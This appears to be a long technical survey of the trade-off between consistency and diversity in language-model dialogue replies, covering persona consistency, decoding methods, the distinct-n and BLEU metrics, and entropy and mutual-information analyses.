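# The trade-off between consistency and diversity in language model replies

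## What consistency and diversity mean for a generated reply

People who build chatbots mostly want their replies to be both consistent and diverse. A reply is consistent if it agrees with its context, which may be the conversation so far, a short description of the speaker (a persona), or a source text that the user has supplied. Replies are diverse if they vary from one question to the next and, to some extent, between several answers to the same question. Researchers have often found that making replies more consistent also makes them less diverse. How real this trade-off is depends a good deal on what they measured, because both words cover several different things.

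*Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot whose persona is a middle-school teacher who has two cats, likes yellow and dislikes country music. When asked about pets, the chatbot fails by saying it has none and then asking a question about sports. Many different replies would have fit the persona, such as "Yes, two cats" or "I do! Are you a cat person?" "I don't know", which chatbots of the 2010s produced constantly, is a bad answer even though it contradicts nothing in the persona and would fit almost any question. Much of the difficulty in defining consistency lies in deciding how to classify such replies.

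### Contradiction and support

Consistency is usually defined as the absence of contradiction. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck et al., 2018) counts a consistency error when a speaker contradicts one of their own earlier utterances, and a persona consistency error when the speaker contradicts the persona. Its contradictions include logical ones, such as having a dog and not having a dog, and also pairs of statements that one person would be unlikely to make, such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events, or being a lawyer and being a doctor.

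To check for such errors automatically, they borrowed the standard task of natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. If the persona has two cats, "Yes, two cats" is an entailment, "I do not have any pets" is a contradiction, and a remark about the weather is neutral. The method compares only two sentences at a time, so it misses contradictions that appear only when three or more sentences are read together. *MoCoRP* (2025) still uses NLI labels for persona dialogue.

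Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, applied the three labels to the conversation history. Their example is a system that claims three cats and then, when someone asks how many, has none. In the training data for their classifier they put "I don't know" in the neutral class, so a dull reply passes any test that looks only for contradictions. (A strict reader may object that someone with two cats does know whether they have pets, and on the broad reading of Welleck and colleagues the reply might even count as a persona error. For most questions the objection doesn't arise.)

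A dull reply such as "I don't know" fails if consistency requires positive support. *Q²* (2021), a method that checks replies by generating questions and answers, uses this stricter standard. An utterance should be grounded in the persona or the history, so neutral claims count as inconsistent. *Score Before You Speak* (2025) instead separates neutral replies from contradictory ones. Its four human evaluators gave 1 to replies that contradict the persona, 2 to replies that neither reflect nor contradict it, and 3 to replies that reflect it. "I don't know" would get a 2, which seems the most informative way to score it.

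When a reply draws on a supplied document, consistency is called faithfulness, a term often used in the strict sense. In their survey, Li and colleagues call an output unfaithful if any part of it is unsupported by the input. Intrinsic errors contradict the source, while extrinsic errors add something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, the source reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary in which the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic error. A summary that adds news of Chinese COVID-19 vaccine trials contains an extrinsic error, even though the news may well be true. Li and colleagues acknowledge that true additions can be useful background.

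The strict sense of consistency rules out much of what makes a conversational reply lively. For example, "Two cats, and no furniture left" fails because the persona includes nothing about furniture.

A reply's consistency may only partly predict how well people rate it. Dziri and colleagues had five native English speakers judge replies in 300 dialogues. Replies that the classifier labelled as entailments tended to score highest, and neutral ones scored below even the contradictions, apparently because many were off topic. This ordering should be treated with some caution because the classifier's labels matched those derived from the human ratings only about half the time, and its training examples of contradiction included sentences of randomly chosen words.

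### Levels of diversity

Diversity is a property of a set, and papers differ over which set. Within a single reply, it means that the words or ideas don't repeat. Per-context diversity is how much several replies to the same context differ, such as ten answers from the cat owner to the same question about pets. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) defines diversity at this level, scoring each set of replies to one context and averaging the scores over contexts. Corpus-level diversity is the variety across the pooled replies to many different contexts.

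A chatbot can have high corpus-level diversity and low per-context diversity, or the reverse. Suppose one chatbot always answers the cat owner's question with "Yes, two cats", the parrot owner's with "Yes, a parrot", and so on through a thousand personas. Its per-context diversity is zero, but its corpus-level diversity is high. A second chatbot picks at random from twenty stock phrases, whatever the question. Its replies vary when it is asked the same question ten times, but it gives only twenty different replies across a thousand questions.

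Personas are one way to raise the corpus-level figure. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) gave simulated interviewees different generated personas and concluded that this can increase the variety of content. In its interviews about sweets, 100 dialogues contained 20,634 different word pairs, slightly more than the baseline's 20,534. Varying how elaborately the interviewees spoke raised the count to 26,117, but their utterances were also about 30% longer on average, and more text contains more different word pairs.

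Replies can also differ in wording (lexical diversity) or in meaning (semantic diversity). Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to answer someone who had missed the first 20 minutes of something. One set of answers, "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", varies the wording but keeps roughly the same meaning. Another set, which includes "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?", varies the meaning. Human raters told the two kinds of set apart well, but distinct-n, a common score based on counting different word sequences, did not. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) likewise found low agreement between scores based on form and scores based on content. It also warns that a random collection of sentences can look very diverse on either kind of score, so a diversity score means little without some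 check on quality.

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that whether variation in a model's output is good or bad depends on the task. The title names four cases. Variation is "magic" in brainstorming and "madness" where a question has one right answer. Sameness is "heaven" where a model must keep to safety rules whatever the prompt, and "sin" where it reduces the range of human groups and cultures to a default. In dialogue, Dhingra wants different users to get different conversations, but wants the replies within each conversation to stay consistent with the preferences that user has established.

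This conceptual argument has no experimental support, but it removes part of the apparent conflict. The same distinction applies to personas. A character can have two cats throughout one conversation, while the character in the next user's conversation has a parrot.

### How a model picks its words

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. The table shows invented probabilities for the first word of a reply to the question about pets, and how some common decoding settings change them.

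| First word | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| I | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.22 |
| No | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sports | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so this reply would always begin with "Yes". Beam search extends several partial replies at once and returns a complete reply with a high total probability. The other methods draw the next token at random. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, while a high one makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. *The Curious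 Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p or nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The number of candidates therefore grows when the probability is spread over many tokens and shrinks when a few tokens hold most of it.

A reply that starts with "No" will probably deny having cats. A temperature of 1.5 raises the chance of "No" from 6% to 10%, and a temperature of 0.5 cuts it to about 1%. Both truncation methods remove it, but setting k = 2 also removes "I", which rules out the good reply "I do! Are you a cat person?" None of these methods checks the reply against the persona. If the model had given "No" the highest probability, greedy decoding would choose it every time.

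Holtzman and colleagues showed both extremes with GPT-2, a 2019 model. Beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense. Tevet and Berant found that decoding settings mostly change the form of the text and have little effect on its content, so the range between these extremes is narrower than it looks.

Developers can no longer change these decoding settings on several current commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. Experiments on decoding settings therefore matter most for models that researchers run themselves.

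### The dull-reply problem

One of the first neural chatbots already had problems with both consistency and diversity. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained networks on IT helpdesk chats and film subtitles to predict the next utterance. The subtitle model answered that it was a lawyer when asked about its job, but a doctor when asked what it did. They also reported that the model's answers were short and sometimes unsatisfying, and "I don't know" recurs in their transcripts.

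Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, traced dull replies to models choosing the most likely reply. For "How old are you?" their baseline model gave "I don't know" an average log-probability of −0.79 and "Twenty-five" −1.64, where closer to zero means more likely. People's ages vary, so each specific answer is rare in the training data, while "I don't know" suits every question. The phrase was also common in their subtitle data, appearing in 0.45% of sentences.

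Their remedy was to score a reply by

log p(reply | context) − λ log p(reply),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The second term counts against replies that are likely whatever the context. A related version, which also scored how well the reply predicted the message before it, did best on Twitter conversations: BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human replies, rose from 4.31 to 5.22, and distinct-2, the share of different word pairs, from 0.107 to 0.270. There was no trade-off between those two scores here.

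Li and colleagues wanted a single reply that wasn't trivial, not many different answers to one question. When they added a technique to make the candidate replies more varied, it produced "I haven't a clue" alongside "I don't know", which differ in wording but not in meaning. Researchers made diversity a goal for chatbots largely to fix replies that had too little to do with the question. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016) separately addressed the chatbot that called itself a lawyer in one reply and a doctor in another. It added a learned representation of each speaker, which made speakers more consistent according to human judges.

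The problem has since changed. Dhingra describes recent findings that repeated samples from one model converge on the same ideas, and that different models converge on the same ideas even when trained separately.

### What a constraint removes

A consistency requirement filters the replies a model might give to a context. It removes the inconsistent ones and redistributes their probability among the rest. The list of possible replies can only get shorter, but the replies users receive may still become more varied.

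Suppose a model answers the question about pets with "I don't know" 80% of the time and with each of ten specific replies 2% of the time. Two answers drawn at random will be identical 64% of the time. If only replies that the persona supports are allowed, and it supports all ten specific replies but not "I don't know", each of the ten becomes 10% likely and two draws match only 10% of the time. The stricter rule therefore raises both per-context diversity and entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. But if the model starts with ten equally likely replies, and nine mention details that the persona lacks, such as ruined furniture, the same rule leaves only "Yes, two cats" and entropy falls to zero.

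Tying replies more closely to their context can make them less varied within each context but more varied across many contexts. Tevet and Berant treat a four-sentence story that needs an ending as a task with little room for variety and a three-word prompt as one with a lot, because a longer context narrows what can follow. Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, expect that tying replies more strongly to the input will make them more specific and so raise corpus-level diversity. These views can both be right because different contexts narrow the possible replies in different ways.

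Loose claims that dialogue is "more diverse" are therefore hard to interpret. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that conversations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were much more diverse than those from a Mistral model, and gives this as the reason Llama was less consistent with its persona prompt. The judgement of diversity came from reading the conversations. Some of that variety may have been livelier talk within the persona, but some may have been the inconsistency itself, since a character who has two cats in one line and none in the next has also given two different answers.

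## How distinct-n and BLEU are computed and why they often disagree

Dialogue papers commonly use distinct-n to measure diversity and BLEU to measure how close replies come to human ones. When a new method raises BLEU and lowers distinct-n, the replies may have become more consistent and less varied. But both scores only count words, and the way they count can be enough to make one rise while the other falls.

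### The two formulas

Li and colleagues introduced distinct-n in their paper on dull replies. The usual formula pools all of a system's replies and takes

distinct-n = number of different n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences.

Distinct-1 counts the different words in a system's replies, and distinct-2 counts the different pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues divided these counts by the amount of text so that long replies would have no advantage. On distinct-1, a system that never repeats a word scores 1, and one that gives the same short answer to thousands of questions scores close to 0. Their distinct-2 divides by the number of words, while many later papers divide by the number of pairs. A four-word reply contains only three pairs, so a system that writes only four-word replies can't score above 0.75 on the original version.

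Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations against translations by people. It starts from precision, the share of a system's n-word sequences that also occur in a human reference. Plain precision is easy to inflate. If the reference is "my dogs make me happy", every word of "dogs dogs dogs dogs" occurs in it. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that a sequence earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference:

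pₙ = clipped number of matching n-word sequences / total number of n-word sequences in the replies.

"Dogs" occurs once in the reference, so the clipped precision is 1/4. That still leaves a loophole, because the one-word reply "dogs" has a precision of 1/1. The brevity penalty (BP) closes it by comparing c, the total length of the replies, with r, the total length of the references:

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r.

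The full score multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the precisions for sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before dividing. BLEU-2 uses only p₁ and p₂. Some researchers multiply the score by 100, so a BLEU of 5 in one paper may be the same as 0.05 in another. The score is zero if any precision is zero, unless the software adds a small correction.

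### Three systems, one persona

Suppose a persona lives in Ohio and has two dogs. Someone asks it where it lives, what it will do later and what makes it happy. The table gives a human reference reply to each question and the replies of three invented systems. Unigram precision (p₁) is the precision for single words.

| | Where do you live? | What will you do later? | What makes you happy? | Distinct-1 | Unigram precision |
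|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | i live in ohio | i will walk my dogs | my dogs make me happy | | |
| System A | i live in ohio | i will walk my dogs | i love my dogs | 9/13 = 0.69 | 11/13 = 0.85 |
| System B | sunny lisbon born and raised | probably karaoke with friends | fresh bread | 11/11 = 1.00 | 0/11 = 0 |
| System C | i do not know | i do not know | i do not know | 4/12 = 0.33 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

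System A uses "i" three times and "my" and "dogs" twice each, so nine of its 13 words are different. Its first two replies match their references exactly, and its third shares two words. System C's two matches are both the word "i". For full BLEU, A's precisions for sequences of two, three and four words are 8/10, 5/7 and 3/4. A has 13 words and the references have 14, so the brevity penalty is 0.93, and the final score is 0.72. B and C both score zero.

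B has the best possible distinct-1 even though its first reply contradicts the persona. As an answer to "Where do you live?", that reply implies that the speaker lives in Portugal, although someone raised in Lisbon could have moved to Ohio. B's other two replies score zero on BLEU even though they are acceptable, since a dog owner in Ohio may well enjoy karaoke and fresh bread.

System C does badly on both distinct-n and BLEU, so the two scores aren't strict opposites. A system that stops saying "i do not know" can improve on both at once. Li and colleagues achieved this by choosing replies by mutual information. Their baseline was much like C. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its output when replying to film dialogue.

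### Repeated persona words

Turning System B into System A one reply at a time separates the effect of consistency from the effect of repeated words.

| Replies | Contradictions | Distinct-1 | Unigram precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| System B | 1 | 11/11 = 1.00 | 0/11 = 0 |
| B with A's first reply | 0 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| B with A's first two replies | 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
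| System A | 0 | 9/13 = 0.69 | 11/13 = 0.85 |

Removing the contradiction does not lower distinct-1. The whole drop comes from the other two changes, which replace acceptable replies with ones that mention the dogs. Someone who requires the persona to support every reply would count those changes as improvements in consistency too. For them, this example shows a real trade-off, because the speaker no longer mentions karaoke or bread and now talks mostly about dogs.

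A persona contains only a few facts, so replies that draw on it keep using the same words. Other kinds of good replies can be repetitive too. *RLCD* (2023), which presents a method for aligning language models with human preferences, found its models about as diverse as the alternatives on distinct-n, except for the smaller model trained to be harmless. That model scored lower because its refusals, though often correct, were somewhat repetitive.

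The right amount of repetition is therefore above zero. The three human references in the example have a distinct-1 of 11/14, or 0.79, which is closer to A's score than to B's perfect score. *Score Before You Speak* reports a related problem with a model that can be asked for better or worse replies. On PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned personas, distinct-1 and distinct-2 fell as the requested quality fell, but the entropy of the word distribution rose. The paper calls for diversity measures that account for the word frequencies in human replies.

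### One reference for many good answers

BLEU suits translation better than conversation because a source sentence determines most of what its translation must contain, while a question such as "What will you do later?" determines very little of the reply. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who reports a break-in to the emergency services. The reference reply is a question about when it happened. "Is anyone hurt or injured?" would be at least as good a reply, but it shares almost no words with the reference.

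To test how much extra reference replies change BLEU scores, researchers took 1,000 everyday conversations and had crowdworkers write four more replies at each of 6,740 points in them. They then scored each system's reply against whichever reference it matched best. In one conversation, a restaurant customer asks for the check, and a model replies that it will "grab it and be right with you". Human raters gave this reply the highest rating. Its BLEU-2 score was 0.0275 against the single original reference, "ok, how was everything?", but rose to 0.3257 with the extra references, several of which also promised to bring the check.

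The effect was large enough to change the ranking of humans and models. With one reference, replies written by people had a BLEU-2 of 0.0513, below three of the four models tested. With several references, the human replies scored 0.1637 and the best model only 0.1061. A score that ranks people below neural networks from 2019 at conversation is hard to trust. Gupta and colleagues suggest that four to eight references per context cover the good answers well enough, but most dialogue datasets supply only one.

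Scoring against a single reference can penalise variety in particular. An unusual reply is unlikely to match the one reference, whereas a reply made of common words will often match a word or two, as C did with "i". How far BLEU favours dull replies also depends on how the references were chosen. Li and colleagues tested on Twitter conversations selected partly for being interesting, so "I don't know" had less to match.

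The two scores disagree in their Twitter results. An older system, which treated replying as a kind of translation, had a distinct-2 of 0.351, more than three times the neural baseline's, but a lower BLEU than the baseline, at 3.60. Here the low BLEU probably did reflect worse replies, since human judges clearly preferred the mutual-information method to the older system, despite the older system's more varied wording.

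### Longer replies lower distinct-n

Distinct-n tends to fall as text gets longer, even when the writer's habits stay the same. Each extra word adds one to the total word count, but it adds to the number of different words only if it hasn't appeared before. If a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 equally likely words, the expected number of different words after C draws is 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^C).

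| Words drawn | Different words expected | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, ran a similar test with sets of 2,000 sentences, some drawn from film subtitles and others from a fixed artificial distribution of words. Distinct-n dropped sharply with sentence length in both kinds of set. They note that psychologists had already found this problem in studies of children's speech, where the ratio declined as a child said more. Li and colleagues had divided by length to keep long replies from gaining an advantage, but the division penalized long replies instead.

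Distinct-n also falls as ordinary prose gets longer. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) scored 500 news articles by adding up the ratios for sequences of one to four words, which gives a maximum of 4. The full articles averaged 452 words and scored 2.637, while their first three sentences averaged 76 words and scored 3.041. The lower score for the full articles reflects their length rather than a poorer vocabulary.

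This matters for methods that correct a reply after generation, because a corrected reply is often longer. Suppose a correction step ties System A's replies more closely to the persona by rewriting them as "i live in ohio with my two dogs", "i will walk my two dogs" and "i love my two dogs". The new replies keep every idea in the old ones and add the number of dogs. The total rises from 13 words to 19, and the number of different words from nine to 11, but distinct-1 falls from 0.69 to 0.58 and distinct-2 from 9/10 to 12/16. Unigram precision also falls, from 11/13 to 11/19, because the added words don't occur in the references for those questions.

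Part of that fall comes from repeating "my two dogs", and an addition about something new would have lowered the score less. Length alone doesn't determine the score either. When Liu and colleagues compared ten ways of training a dialogue model on everyday conversations, the one with the longest replies, at 11.3 words on average, also had the highest distinct-1. When replies get longer, a fall in distinct-n is weak evidence that variety decreased, but a rise is stronger evidence that it increased.

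One fix is to compare equal amounts of text. *RLCD* takes 10,000 words from each method and cuts every reply to 20 words, but cutting hides any repetition later in a reply. If replies are cut to the length of the shortest system's output, adding a new system can mean rescoring all the others. Researchers can instead ask the model to keep its replies short. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that a length limit in the prompt substantially improved diversity scores. The paper attributes this to the model repeating itself less, though shorter text would probably have raised some of the scores anyway.

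Liu and colleagues proposed a version of distinct-n that adjusts for length, but it still only counts words. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that this score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a story-writing task while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Why neither score measures consistency

BLEU compares a reply with a reference reply, not with the persona. If the persona lives in Ohio and the reference is "i live in ohio", the reply "i live in iowa" contradicts the persona but matches three of its four words, while "near downtown columbus" matches none, even though Columbus is in Ohio. Similarly, adding "not" to "i will walk my dogs" reverses the meaning, but five of the six words still match. BLEU therefore doesn't distinguish a wrong fact from an unexpected but correct one. It may still track consistency loosely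 when the references often mention persona facts, because a reply that shares their words will then tend to share the facts.

Distinct-n doesn't depend on the question, the persona or the references. If System A gave its replies in the wrong order and answered "Where do you live?" with "i love my dogs", its distinct-1 would still be 9/13. Spelling mistakes can even raise the score, because a misspelt word usually counts as a new one. Niu and Bansal (*AVGOUT*, 2020) trained models on technical-support chats to avoid overused words, and found that the models sometimes produced typos, which are rarer than the correct spellings. They used human judges partly for this reason. They also chose not to use BLEU, and instead checked whether replies mentioned the same technical actions and objects as the human answers.

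Anyone interested in consistency therefore has to measure it separately. *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* (2024), a study of persona dialogue, comes close to doing so. It reports one score for diversity, which includes distinct-n, and another for similarity to five expert-written replies, which includes BLEU. A third score, for quality, comes from a trained evaluator. It combines persona consistency with how logical, interesting and colloquial the reply is, so a lively reply that contradicts the persona might still score fairly well.

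### One context or a whole corpus

What distinct-n measures also depends on which replies are scored together. Stasaski and Hearst (2023), in *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation*, note that it is usually a corpus-level score, based on one reply to each conversation in a test set. Per-context scores, based on several replies to the same conversation, can rank systems differently. If System A answers "i live in ohio" all three times it is asked where it lives, its per-context distinct-1 is 4/12. System C gets the same score for answering "i do not know" three times, although A scored far higher when the replies to all three questions were scored together.

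Distinct-n exposes dull replies only when replies to many contexts are pooled. On its own, "i do not know" has a distinct-1 of 1, since no word repeats. Niu and Bansal contrast "I am sure that I don't know about it", which is long and boring, with "Dad was mean", which is short and informative. The boring reply still scores 8/9 on its own, and the pooled score would fall only if the model repeated that reply across many contexts.

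Pooled scores shrink as the test set grows, for the same reason that they shrink with longer replies. In English text, the number of different words grows very roughly with the square root of the length, so four times as many replies of the same kind would about halve distinct-1. The neural baseline of Li and colleagues scored 0.023 over some 2,000 Twitter conversations, so its score can't be compared with the 0.69 that System A gets from three replies. An average of per-context scores doesn't shrink when researchers add contexts, although it still depends on how many replies they collect for each one.

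In long conversations, a pooled score may reflect how people talk about one topic more than how many topics come up. *Cohesive Conversations* (2024), a study of simulated dialogues between several AI agents, addresses this by using a model to summarise each dialogue and computing distinct-n on the summaries. This should make the score a better measure of topic variety, though any stock phrases the summarising model tends to use will also affect it.

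Per-context distinct-n has a different weakness, since it scores nonsense as highly as sensible replies if both are equally varied. Gupta and colleagues instead match each human reference to the closest of the system's several replies and average the resulting scores. A system scores well only if its replies are both varied and suitable, but the method needs several references for every context.

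The right amount of variety in replies depends on what the other person has just said. Stasaski and Hearst compare "Are you free tonight?" with "I'm sorry I kept you waiting." Writers answered the question with a yes, a no, a proposed time or a reminder of a work event, while most answers to the apology amounted to "no problem", so a chatbot that gives five similar replies to an apology is behaving much as people do.

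## What mathematics says about the trade-off

An equation from information theory links corpus-level diversity, per-context diversity and dependence on the context. Under this equation, replies can both depend more on their contexts and become more varied across a corpus. Other theorems do show conflicts, but between somewhat different properties. One describes what happens to good text at high temperatures, and several concern whether a generator that stops making mistakes can still cover a whole language.

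### Entropy and dependence on context

The entropy of a model's replies measures how hard they are to predict. If the model gives reply y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over all possible replies. A model that always gives the same reply has an entropy of 0. Four equally likely replies give 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which one the model chose, and eight give 3 bits.

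Now draw a context X at random from a test set and let the model answer it with a reply Y. The entropy of the replies splits into two terms:

H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y).

H(Y) is the entropy of the replies to all contexts pooled together, so it corresponds to corpus-level diversity. H(Y|X) is the entropy of the replies to one context, averaged over the contexts, and corresponds to per-context diversity. I(X;Y), the mutual information between context and reply, measures how much a reply reveals about its context. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) uses mutual information to choose prompt templates. High mutual information means the model is confident about each input but doesn't favour the same answer for all of them.

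Suppose there are four equally likely personas, and someone asks each about pets. One persona has two cats, one has a parrot, one has a dog and one has a goldfish. The table compares four invented models, with all values in bits.

| How the model replies | Corpus-level diversity | Per-context diversity | Dependence on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One fitting reply for each persona | 2 | 0 | 2 |
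| One of four stock replies, drawn at random whatever the persona | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Two equally likely fitting replies for each persona, eight in all | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Replacing "I don't know" with one fitting reply per persona raises dependence on context and corpus-level diversity by 2 bits each. Adding a second fitting reply for each persona then raises both kinds of diversity by 1 bit and leaves dependence unchanged. Neither step involves a trade-off, which appears only if corpus-level diversity stays fixed. The model with one fitting reply per persona and the model with random stock replies both have 2 bits of corpus-level diversity, but the first model's replies vary only with the persona, while the second's vary only by chance.

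How much replies can depend on the context is limited, because a reply can't contain more information about the context than the context itself does. With four equally likely personas, the limit is 2 bits. Once replies identify the persona perfectly, corpus-level diversity can grow further only if per-context diversity grows too.

The equation also helps explain why Li and colleagues' remedy for dull replies raised distinct-2. When λ is 1, their score averaged over contexts and replies is the mutual information. Increasing the mutual information raises corpus-level entropy unless per-context diversity falls by at least as much.

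Replies can depend on context without being consistent with it. A model could tell the cat owner's friend "I have no cats", the parrot owner's friend "I have no parrot", and so on. Every reply would contradict its persona but also identify it, so the model would get the same 2, 0 and 2 bits as the one that always answers correctly.

Real replies seldom repeat word for word, which makes these quantities hard to estimate. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) uses the similarities among prompts and among outputs instead of counting identical ones. It splits a diversity score into a part that remains when the prompt is known and a part that comes from the prompts. The score is the product of the two parts, because it behaves like a number of distinct outputs rather than a number of bits. In the last row of the table, for example, two replies per persona times four personas gives eight replies.

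*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) also measures entropy through similarities, because estimating entropy separately for each fixed prompt is usually infeasible. It finds that continuations from the OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo models have lower conditional entropy than their training data. These models therefore continue a given context in less varied ways than people's writing would suggest, even without an instruction to keep to a persona.

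High per-context diversity can also hide the fact that a model's replies hardly depend on its input. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents by reinforcement learning on tasks such as planning, mathematics and web navigation. The agents' written reasoning sometimes varied from one attempt to the next but hardly depended on the problem, like the random stock replies in the table. To detect this, the researchers computed the likelihood of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in a batch and checked whether it was highest under the prompt that had produced it. With 64 prompts, reasoning that doesn't depend on its prompt passes this test only one time in 64.

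One of their estimates of mutual information correlated at 0.39 with final task performance, while entropy correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. The 0.39 correlation is only moderate and concerns reasoning rather than conversation. Still, these results are a reason to distrust per-context diversity as a sign of quality unless mutual information has also been measured.

### Adding to the context

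Cukier (2026), drawing on a standard textbook, writes in *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* that "conditioning can only reduce entropy". This rule holds for averages within one fixed joint distribution of contexts and replies, so it does not imply that a longer persona must leave less room for variety.

Suppose three quarters of people have no pets and always answer "No", while the remaining quarter have pets and choose among four equally likely replies. Someone who doesn't know which group a speaker belongs to faces 1.31 bits of entropy. Learning the group cuts this to 0 bits for people without pets but raises it to 2 bits for pet owners. Entropy therefore falls to 0.5 bits on average, even though pet owners' replies become harder to predict.

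*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) derives the same relation for rewritten prompts. The entropy of the outputs under a prompt equals the average entropy under its rewritten versions plus the mutual information between output and version. Mutual information is never negative, so the average can't exceed the entropy under the original prompt. The derivation requires the original prompt to produce the same distribution of outputs as using a rewritten version picked at random.

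An ordinary language model computes a separate distribution for each prompt, and nothing forces the distribution for a short prompt to be an average of those for longer prompts. For example, a model might always answer "I don't know" without a persona, but choose between two equally likely replies when given any of the four personas. Each persona then raises the entropy from 0 to 1 bit. This violates no theorem, because the distribution without a persona isn't a mixture of the distributions with one. A model that had learned the joint distribution of human conversation perfectly would obey the rule at temperature 1, but real models are imperfect and developers often change the decoding settings. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a longer prompt narrows the replies, for instance by comparing replies before and after parts of the prompt are removed.

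Added context can even be a source of variety. In *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), a model first draws an intent, which describes what to say, and then writes a reply to fit it. The entropy of the reply is

H(reply) = H(intent) + H(reply | intent) − H(intent | reply).

The last term is the uncertainty about the intent that remains after reading the reply. Raising the reply's temperature makes its wording more random, but it also weakens the link to the intent, so the last term grows too. At an extremely high temperature, the reply no longer depends on the intent, and the last term cancels the first. The paper therefore recommends a higher temperature for the intent than for the reply. The same equation holds for entropy over meanings instead of wordings. The advice matters most there, because random characters have plenty of entropy but no meaning.

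The paper also treats a higher intent temperature as certain to raise the entropy of replies, which requires an extra assumption. If the most common intent allows a thousand replies and a rare one allows only one, making the two intents equally likely lowers that entropy.

### Temperature, precision and recall

Varied nonsense raises entropy as readily as varied good replies do. Precision and recall avoid this problem by comparing the model with a target distribution of good text. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) uses both measures to work out the effect of temperature.

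Here P is the target distribution of texts and Q is the model's distribution. In the simplest definitions, precision is the probability that a text drawn from Q is possible under P, and recall is the probability that a text drawn from P is possible under Q. If P contained only the replies that fit a given persona, precision would measure consistency, and recall would measure what share of the fitting replies the model can produce.

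The simple version of recall is useless for temperature. A language model gives every text at least a tiny probability at any temperature above zero, so its recall is always 1. Verine and colleagues therefore use a version that compares probabilities:

precision α = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)), recall β = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ),

where the sums run over all texts x and λ is a positive number. For large λ, precision approaches the total probability that the model gives to good texts. For small λ, recall counts a good text as fully covered if the model gives it at least λ times its target probability.

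For example, a target distribution might give four good replies a probability of 0.25 each, while the model gives them 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 and gives the remaining 0.05 to a bad reply. Precision at large λ is then 0.95. At λ = 0.4, a good reply counts fully towards recall if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.10. Three replies therefore count fully and the fourth counts half, so recall is 0.875.

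The main theorem puts a ceiling on precision at temperature t:

α ≤ (number of good texts / V^L) × e^(ZL/t).

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, L is the length of the texts in tokens, and Z is the largest gap between any two of the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities. The upper bound on recall is the same expression divided by λ. The proof uses the fact that, with a gap of at most Z, no token can have a probability above e^(Z/t)/V at temperature t. As the temperature rises, that limit falls towards 1/V, where the model chooses tokens uniformly at random and rarely produces good text.

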